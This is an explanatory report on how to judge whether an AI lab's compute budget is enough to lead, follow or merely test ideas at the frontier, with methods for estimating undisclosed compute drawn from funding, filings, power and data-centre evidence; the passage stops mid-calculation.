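# Judging whether an AI lab's compute budget can sustain competitive frontier research

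## What a compute budget pays for, and what "enough" means

Compute is the computing capacity used to develop or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. An AI lab needs it to run experiments, to train the model it plans to release, and then to run that model for customers. Researchers can seldom tell from theory alone whether a change will improve a model, so they train models with and without the change and compare the results. Compute budgets differ between labs by factors of ten or more. A lab with a small budget may have good ideas and still fall short of the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the labs that make them.

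Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the test case for the methods of judging a budget. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. He has argued that SSI has enough compute. By late November 2026, it had raised about $8 billion and released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), which invested in SSI in July, expects its newest systems to increase SSI's compute tenfold.

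### Chips and units

Most of the calculations in training and running a model can happen in parallel. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that AI chips, the best known of which are graphics processing units (GPUs), handle parallel work far more efficiently than an ordinary computer's processor. In practice, then, a lab's compute is a fleet of these chips in data centres. People measure it in several units because sources report different quantities. A technical paper may give the size of a training run, a press report may give a cloud bill, and a company presentation may give a figure for electrical power.

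The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts a combined multiplication and addition as two. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run whose size was publicly known in mid-2026, took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

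No workload keeps a chip at its peak speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for the main phases of training and less for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and reward, and it spends much of that phase generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

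Cloud companies sell compute by the chip-hour, one chip for one hour. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used ...* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

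Power, in megawatts or gigawatts, is a cruder measure of compute because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives about 945 H100e per megawatt for a mix of Nvidia chips typical of late 2025, and 754 for Amazon's Trainium2.

Denain and Wu link FLOP to dollars with one formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

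The first division gives chip-hours, because an hour has 3,600 seconds. Reversing the calculation converts money to FLOP. For example, a lab might spend $100 million a year renting chips.

| Unit | What $100 million a year buys | How to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 50 million | $2 per H100-hour |
| H100-equivalents | about 5,700, running all year | 8,760 hours in a year |
| Power | about 6 megawatts | 945 H100e per megawatt |
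| FLOP | about 4.5×10^25 | 25% utilisation of a 989 teraFLOP-per-second peak |

The peak in the last row is the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second. Denain and Wu use the 16-bit figure unless a developer reports training in 8-bit. The choice between the two figures can by itself nearly double or halve an estimate.

Two dollars per GPU-hour is within Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that GPU-hour prices rose roughly 30% in the first months of 2026. A rise of that size cuts what a fixed budget buys by nearly a quarter.

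H100-equivalents (H100e) are based on peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, so two fleets with the same H100e can perform differently on real work. Memory and the links between chips matter a good deal when a model is generating text, which is why Epoch AI published a separate index for text generation in November 2026. H100e is adequate for comparing labs whose compute differs tenfold, but it is a poor basis for ranking two labs that differ by a fifth.

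### Renting and owning

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' hardware, which they share with cloud customers or with the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

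The main reason to rent is that buying requires so much capital. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had a capital cost of $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. That comes to $50,000 each, against about $17,500 for a year's rent at $2 an hour. A buyer therefore spends nearly three years' rent up front, before paying for electricity or staff. A young lab rarely has that much money, and one that does may not want to commit it to chips that will age while its research plans change.

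Renting compute can be inflexible because contracts may run for years. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through such contracts. Labs can also rent out compute they own. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. A lab's research capacity therefore depends on the compute it can use, whoever owns it.

### Four uses of compute

A lab divides its compute among experiments, final training runs, inference for customers and inference for its own researchers. Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program.

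R&D compute consists of final training runs and experiment compute. A final training run produces a released model, and it includes the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable one. Researchers use experiment compute to train small and medium-sized models to see which ideas work, generate synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for training another), and train some large models that the lab never releases. Experiment compute is easy to overlook because published figures for "the cost of training" a model usually refer to the final run, which took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

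A dollar spent on experiments also tends to buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training. Chips sit idle between short runs, jobs fail, and researchers stop to find errors, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. The share of a lab's spending that goes to experiments will therefore overstate the share of its FLOP that they use.

Inference for customers brings in revenue that can pay for more research, but it also occupies chips. A lab with no customers can use all its chips for research, as Sutskever has argued in defence of SSI's budget, but it has to rely on investors' money. Labs that sell access to their models can move some chips between inference and research, within the limits of their commitments to customers. They may not be able to do this with chips that a cloud partner uses to run their models for the partner's own customers, so Epoch AI considers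 it debatable whether those chips belong in a lab's total.

Inference for the lab's own researchers is the hardest of the four to classify. When a researcher has a model write code, check results or run an experiment unattended, the chips do the same kind of work as they do for a paying customer. But this inference serves research, so by purpose it counts as experiment compute, which is part of R&D compute. A lab's accounts may still record it under inference. Misclassifying it causes a larger error as models do more of the research.

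### Three standards of sufficiency

Whether a budget is "enough" depends on the aim, and people often disagree about small labs because they have different aims in mind. Three standards cover most of these aims.

The lowest standard is enough compute to show that a new idea works. A lab meets it when it can train models of several sizes with and without the idea, and establish that the benefit is real and persists as the models grow. The compute needed depends mainly on the idea and hardly at all on what other labs spend, although sceptics may demand larger demonstrations as frontier models grow.

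The next meaning of "enough" is enough to follow the frontier at a lag, which means producing models about as capable as the best ones were some months or years earlier. A follower can skip much of the searching because it can read publications, hear rumours, train on a leading model's outputs (distillation), or benefit from knowing that something is possible. A claim that a budget is enough to follow is vague without a stated lag, since a lab content to be two years behind needs far less compute than one trying to stay a few months behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models in the first half of 2026.

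The highest standard is a budget large enough to lead, which means producing the most capable model in existence, at least for a time. Whether a lab's budget meets this standard also depends on its rivals' budgets, which grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and did so again in 2025. A lab that began 2024 with a tenth of OpenAI's compute and added none would have had about 1/40 as much as OpenAI by the end of that year and about 1/160 by the end of 2025.

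Epoch AI counts as frontier developers, in principle, both the labs with the most compute and labs with less compute that compete with them in capabilities or technical progress, such as the leading Chinese labs. This is the right definition for judging whether a budget is sufficient, because if "frontier" meant "biggest spender", every small budget would be insufficient by definition.

### One budget, two verdicts

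Suppose the lab in the table spends its entire $100 million a year on research, and its researchers think of a training method that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. To test the method, they train one model with it and one without it at each of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The six runs total about 2.2×10^24 FLOP, or 2.5 million chip-hours, and cost about $5 million, or $10 million if they achieve only half the utilisation in the table. Even at the higher cost, the lab can afford ten such tests a year, enough for several of its ideas to fail. An advantage that held at all three compute levels would be good evidence that the method works, so the budget comfortably meets the first standard.

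Now suppose the lab wants to lead, and the best existing model took 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the Grok 4 run. The new method halves the requirement to 2.5×10^26 FLOP, which is still about 280 million chip-hours, or $560 million. The lab would spend more than five years of its entire budget on a single run just to match the best existing model. To do that with one year's budget, leaving nothing for experiments, it would need an elevenfold efficiency gain. It would also be betting that a method it had tested at 10^24 FLOP still worked at a scale hundreds of times larger.

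Secrecy also matters, because a richer rival that learns of the method can apply it with more compute and raise the level the small lab has to beat. Whether the same $100 million would be enough to follow rather than lead depends on how far behind the lab is willing to be and how much it can copy.

### Who needs the answer

People who ask whether a lab has enough compute have different standards in mind. Forecasters mostly care about the highest standard, because they want to know which labs could produce the most capable systems, and when. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has estimated SSI's compute in 2028 and the date of SSI's first frontier-class model. A forecaster who thought a lab could follow but never lead would predict a later date for its first frontier-class model, or give the lab less weight in predictions about the whole field.

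An early investor may be satisfied with the lowest standard, that the money will last until the lab has shown its idea works, because that result can justify a larger round to pay for scale. The investor then has to decide how much to put in now and what to ask for before putting in more. Investors can sometimes see evidence that outsiders cannot. For example, NVIDIA says it obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before it invested.

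The answer affects which labs governments should watch. Some rules and proposals apply only to models above a compute threshold, and people who discuss these thresholds often mean the compute used in the final training run. If a lab can reach the frontier with a run well below the threshold, officials need another way to find it. Otherwise, they can concentrate on a handful of large computing fleets.

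Prospective staff have the most personal stake in a lab's compute budget, since a researcher's share of the chips limits which experiments they can run. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "industry-leading levels of compute" when recruiting for Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. A candidate comparing such an offer with one from a small lab would benefit from asking about compute per researcher as well as total compute, and how long each lab can keep paying for it.

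## Estimating the compute of a lab that discloses little

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over several years, which it gave in gigawatts. Outsiders have to estimate any other lab's compute from its finances, its suppliers' accounts, chip shipments and data centers. This evidence mostly covers total compute, without separating research from serving customers.

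### When there is no model to measure

Many published estimates of AI compute start from a released model. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.6×10^25 FLOP. When a developer keeps its parameter and token counts secret, analysts can sometimes infer them from the model's speed, price or test scores, but they can't do this for a lab that has released nothing.

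Even when a lab has released a model, the compute used to train it is weak evidence of how many chips the lab has. At 35% utilisation, 16,000 H100s would take about 76 days to complete a run of that size, and 160,000 would take about eight. Meta used 16,000, but Epoch AI estimates that its AI lab had the equivalent of around 248,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Meta later used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, so a lab that has released no model may still have a large fleet.

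### Money raised as a ceiling

Start-ups often announce how much they have raised even when they keep their research secret. An analyst can convert that into a number of chips by estimating the most the lab could have spent in a year and dividing by the cost of renting one chip for the whole year. For example, $1 billion a year rents about 76,000 chips at $1.50 per chip-hour, or about 38,000 at $3.00.

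The result is an upper bound, because the lab also pays staff and may not have spent all the money it raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees but would not immediately add any chips.

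The ceiling can also be too low for a lab with customers. Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, yet its reported compute bills from the start of 2023 to September 2026 total about $28.5 billion. Revenue paid for much of the difference. Loans and computing credits from a cloud company can have the same effect.

Estimating compute from the money a lab has raised works best when the lab has no revenue and little debt. Such a lab cannot have spent more than it raised, and if it discloses its cash balance, that balance can be subtracted from the limit. Uncertainty about the price per chip-hour still leaves the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

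### Filings by labs and their suppliers

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a registration statement, Form S-1, that includes its accounts. Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. It reported compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion for the quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*. The difference, $8.945 billion, matches the first-half figure in the original filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

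This expense line does not separate research from serving customers, so Sacra cautions that comparing it with revenue does not give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* discusses a margin in connection with the prospectus, but a margin alone is not enough to work out how many chips the researchers use.

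The filing also makes it possible to check leaked figures, which estimates for private labs often rely on. In May, Epoch AI cited press reports that Anthropic's compute spending would rise from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute expense implies about $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. The press figures were within about 12% of those estimates.

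Converting the third-quarter expense to a number of chips requires a price, and Anthropic paid more than one. It spent $5.0 billion of the total on short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in one quarter, largely because of this premium.

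Suppose multi-year compute cost $1.50 per H100e-hour and short-term compute cost $3.00. Anthropic's spending would have paid for about 2.2 million H100e over the 2,208 hours in the quarter. An analyst who applied $1.50 to the whole bill would get 3.0 million, about a third too many.

Suppliers' filings can reveal what a customer has kept private. SpaceX, which owns the lab formerly called xAI (now SpaceXAI), filed an S-1 in May 2026, months before Anthropic's accounts became public. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, for capacity at the Colossus and Colossus II data centres. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying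 $1.25 Billion a Month*.

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. That works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At the same price, the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX would rent about 380,000 H100e, which fits what Anthropic is known to have rented: all of Colossus 1, with roughly 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. At an ordinary market price of $2 per H100e-hour, the estimate would be about 856,000 H100e, more than twice as high.

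Accounts can also help when they don't name customers. US companies often disclose when a single customer provides more than 10% of their revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave reported about $2 billion in revenue, with 45% from one customer, 20% from another and no more than 10% from any other customer. Epoch AI says the two large customers are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. It concludes that Meta, which had signed a contract averaging $2.3 billion a year, was still paying CoreWeave at a rate of at most $800 million a year.

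Because of the same threshold, a small lab could spend $700 million a year at CoreWeave without appearing in CoreWeave's accounts, and far more at Amazon or Google, whose revenues are much larger.

### Electrical power converted to chips

OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to H100 equivalents (H100e), and dividing the gigawatts by the H100e gives the power capacity per H100e.

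| End of year | Power | Estimated H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 1,940 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 1,550 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 1,090 |

The conversion depends on whether the gigawatts measure IT power (the peak draw of the servers and networking) or the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Facility power is typically 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power, so mistaking it for IT power could overstate the number of chips by as much as 70%. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because facility power would imply surprisingly little compute for 2025.

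The next input is the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions resembled what Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier. It then divides the power given to each type of chip by the watts that one chip needs, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, and a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090. Epoch AI then multiplies each chip count by that chip's H100e rating and adds the results to get the total.

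Power per H100e falls because newer chips do more computation per watt. A GB200 draws 44% more power than an H100 but has 2.53 times its peak speed, so it needs about 826 watts per H100e. The older A100 needs nearly 3,000, since it draws about 930 watts and has roughly a third of the H100's 8-bit speed. OpenAI's average fell as it added newer chips, so its estimated compute grew 17-fold over two years while its power grew 9.5-fold. The 1.3 gigawatts it added in 2025 powered about 1.36 million H100e, at around 960 watts each.

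An analyst who knows a lab's power capacity but not its chips can therefore estimate its compute only within a wide range. A capacity of 1.9 gigawatts would support about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and about 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Rounding also matters for small figures. OpenAI's 0.2 gigawatts could have been anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the figure could be off by up to 25% in either direction.

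The method is even weaker when the power figure comes from a rival. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, so Epoch AI allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than Blackwell, but raising their assumed share of the fleet from 20% to 80% lowers the compute estimate by only 15%.

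### Chip sales and data centres

Analysts can estimate the world's total AI compute from chip sales. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI describes using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and media reports to estimate how many chips of each model Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied. Multiplying each count by the chip's rated performance and adding the results gives a world total, which analysts can divide among the companies known to have bought the chips.

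Some of the chips sold are still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million were running by then, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters. CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks, but overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025.

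A world total is useful for checking estimates of the largest labs' fleets, which have to fit within it along with everyone else's, but not for detecting a small lab's fleet. The 38,000 to 76,000 chips that $1 billion a year rents would be less than half a percent of a world total of 20 million H100e, far smaller than the uncertainty in that total.

Epoch AI estimates the power, compute and capital cost of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It finds the sites through company announcements, news outlets, social media and other databases. Cooling equipment, which is often visible from above, indicates how much heat a building can shed and so how much power its chips can draw.

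Epoch AI estimates, for example, that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips were running at Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. At 871 watts each, they would draw about 610 megawatts. Each chip has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so the campus has roughly 470,000 H100e. Amazon has another site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, and Anthropic is probably its only user too, though the evidence is thinner. Based on these two campuses, Anthropic seems to have had at least 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting any Nvidia or Google chips.

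Satellite images can also date an expansion. SpaceX disclosed how large Colossus 2 was at the end of March 2026 but not at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from images that the site still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January.

An image cannot show who is using the chips. Analysts can attribute New Carlisle to Anthropic because many reports say that Amazon built it for Anthropic. But a small lab usually rents part of a building shared with other customers. At $2 per H100e-hour, $1 billion a year rents about 57,000 H100e, which would need about 47 megawatts if the chips were GB200s, less than a tenth of the power at New Carlisle.

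### Staff numbers and job postings

Headcount is easier to find than compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a database of staff, funding and compute, and it also includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. An analyst could multiply a lab's headcount by the compute per employee at a similar lab, but the result would be a guess, because labs differ so much in how they use their staff.

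Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, a twofold difference between two companies in the same business. A secretive lab with no sales staff may differ from both by much more. The headcounts are also uncertain, and published figures for OpenAI have differed by about a factor of two.

Automation further weakens the link between headcount and compute use. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A research team can now use far more compute than it did a few months ago without hiring anyone.

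Job postings are mainly useful as evidence of a lab's plans. A lab that advertises for engineers to write low-level code for Google's chips probably has some of those chips or expects to get them. A lab that hires people to negotiate electricity contracts is probably planning its own site. But postings don't show how much compute is involved, and a lab may leave one up long after filling the job, or never fill it. They can support an estimate made by another method, but they should rarely change it by much.

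### The five largest labs at the end of 2025

Epoch AI used these methods to estimate the compute of five labs in December 2025. Epoch AI thinks each 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The last column shows the top of the interval divided by the bottom.

| Lab | Median H100e | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
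| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres. Even so, Epoch AI's methodology page gives a slightly different figure of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, because Epoch AI accounts there for the chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

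Google DeepMind's and Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute is the hardest to estimate. Their parent companies publish detailed accounts but don't disclose how many of their chips go to the labs.

For Google, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that the company owns and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that its cloud business uses about half of its machine-learning compute, but DeepMind's compute falls in both halves. The cloud half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models as well as chips rented to outside companies, and the other half includes DeepMind's research as well as search and advertising. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. That overall share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the final estimate.

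Meta's systems for choosing posts and advertisements pose a similar problem. The company said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. That doesn't limit the lab to less than half of Meta's AI spending, because capital spending includes things other than AI. If AI took 70% of capital spending, for example, Meta could put 51% of the total into its core business and the other 49% into the lab, which would then get 70% of the AI spending. Epoch AI chose a lab share of about half, with a range of 33% to 81%, and called the choice "vibe-sy".

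The estimate also depends on how frontier AI is defined. Some DeepMind research may support Google's ordinary products, and more data about Google's chips would not settle whether that research counts.

### How fast the leaders' spending is growing

These estimates are now a year old, and the leaders have grown a great deal since. Anthropic's third-quarter expense is equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's growth at about fourfold a year and OpenAI's at about threefold. Anthropic's most recent growth was a little faster, with spending up 4.8-fold from the third quarter of 2025, when its filings imply it spent about $2.05 billion.

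OpenAI spent a reported $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at their recent rates, Anthropic would catch up in roughly a year. A lab spending $1 billion a year has about 2.5% of Anthropic's current compute budget.

Growth in spending is only a rough guide to growth in chips. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute at high short-term prices, so its fleet probably grew by less than 4.8-fold. Over longer periods, spending growth tends to understate fleet growth, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. An estimate of current compute should exclude the $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's amended filing, because they mostly pay for capacity in later years.

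### Combining the evidence into one range

Each method multiplies or divides several uncertain numbers. Combining their extremes gives too wide a range, because the numbers are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Suppose a lab with no revenue could have spent between $200 million and $800 million on compute last year, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The lab could have rented about 7,600 chips all year with the lowest spending and highest price, or about 61,000 with the highest spending and lowest price, an eightfold range.

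A Monte Carlo model allows for this. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value from each, calculates the answer and repeats the process thousands of times. Epoch AI reports the median of the results and a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the ranges in the example are 90% intervals and the distributions are lognormal (symmetric on a log scale), the median is about 21,500 chips and the 90% interval is about 10,000 to 47,000.

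The analyst can then discard any draws from the distribution that violate a firm limit. For example, the lab's disclosed cash might rule out spending more than $500 million, or a supplier might state that it provides the lab with at least 15,000 chips.

Comparing separate estimates from two methods for the same date can expose a bad assumption. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI got 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from cloud spending. For the end of 2024, the estimates were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000, though their intervals overlapped. Epoch AI chose the power estimate because OpenAI had disclosed its year-end power directly, whereas annual spending has to be converted into a rate for a single day.

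Anthropic's compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, while its power, according to OpenAI's memo, was about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's filing now gives better evidence on spending. Anthropic reported spending $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and press reports put the full year at $6.8 billion, which leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. It then spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Averaging the two quarters and annualizing the result gives a rate of about $11.6 billion a year at the end of December 2025.

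An analyst might be 90% confident that Anthropic paid an average of between $1.00 and $2.00 per H100e-hour, a range set low to allow for cheaper Amazon and Google chips. At those prices, $11.6 billion a year would rent 660,000 to 1.33 million H100e, with a median of about 940,000. The power method gives a higher median of 1.19 million, which implies a price of only about $1.11 per H100e-hour. That is low but possible.

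One way to merge the two estimates is to average their logarithms, weighting each by the inverse square of its interval's width on a log scale, so that the more precise estimate counts for more. Here the widths are nearly equal, so they get similar weight. The combined estimate is about 1.05 million H100e, with a 90% interval of roughly 820,000 to 1.35 million. This interval is narrower than either of the originals, and the median is about 12% below Epoch AI's.

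Averaging the power and spending estimates justifies a narrower range only if their errors are independent. The errors may be close to independent here, because the power figure came from a rival's memo and most of the spending figures came from Anthropic's accounts. Two newspaper reports of the same leaked budget would count as one piece of evidence, so averaging their figures should not narrow the range.

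## How much of the budget reaches research

Estimates of a lab's total compute combine research with serving customers. Analysts usually separate the two by subtracting the cost of customer inference from the lab's total compute spending, which leaves R&D compute. They then subtract the estimated cost of the final training runs for the lab's released models, which leaves experiment compute. Because analysts don't measure experiment compute directly, errors in the other figures carry over into it.

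### Compute as a share of all spending

A lab has to pay for more than chips. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of Anthropic and two smaller developers from China, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, which don't separate staff from other costs.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
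|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Converting these companies' whole budgets into research chips would overstate their research compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. A lab with no customers has no customer inference to pay for, but staff costs can still be a large share of a small budget. Staff costs are a smaller share at Anthropic's present scale. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, about two-thirds of it in stock, compared with $9.9 billion on compute.

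### Separating inference from research

Analysts can work out the cost of inference from revenue and gross margin when a lab's accounts or leaked documents don't give it directly. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic expected $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 at a gross margin of 40%. The other 60%, $2.7 billion, is the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI treats all of it as inference. The same report put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute.

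Those were projections from December 2025 that Anthropic labelled "optimistic", but the totals have held up fairly well. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue for the year at $4.585 billion, and the combined $6.8 billion of compute is consistent with the nine-month figure in Anthropic's filing. Neither figure shows how the $6.8 billion divides between training and inference.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a projection of $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for that year was $16.3 billion, so a little over half went to research. This share combines a projection with a later report, and a $1 billion error in the projection would change it by six percentage points.

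| Lab and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | about $7.3 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The table helps compare a lab without customers to one with many. Leaving out inference shrinks OpenAI's compute budget by a factor of about 1.4 in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. That difference matters when comparing labs of similar size, but it removes only a small part of a tenfold gap. Sutskever's defence of SSI's budget relies on leaving out inference.

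Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and that serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. The margin method can check that estimate. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the same six months at $16.286 billion, so if inference cost less than a third of the compute bill, the margin on inference must have been above about 82%.

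Margins that high are possible but not certain. In May 2026, according to R&D World, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70%. It later put the margin on one model, Opus 4.8, above 85%. In the first half of 2026, inference would have cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill, with an 85% margin across all sales. With a 70% margin, it would have cost $4.9 billion, or 55%, and customers would have used more compute than researchers. Each percentage point of margin moves $163 million between inference and research. The method was less sensitive to the margin in 2025, when revenue was smaller than the compute bill.

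If Downing's figures are right, Anthropic's research share rose as its sales grew, while OpenAI's fell between 2024 and 2025. Revenue growth alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a lab has left for research. At OpenAI's 2025 split, the $50 billion it expected to spend in 2026 would include about $28 billion for R&D, but the R&D share had fallen by 19 points the year before and could have changed by as much again.

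### Pricing a final training run

To estimate the cost of a released model's final training run, analysts first estimate its FLOP from the model's parameters and training tokens, counting six FLOP per parameter per token. Processing a token uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those analysts count only the parameters in use.

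A model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion = 3×10^24 FLOP. Suppose its developer trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. Denain and Wu take the H800's peak speed as 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. Their cost formula then gives:

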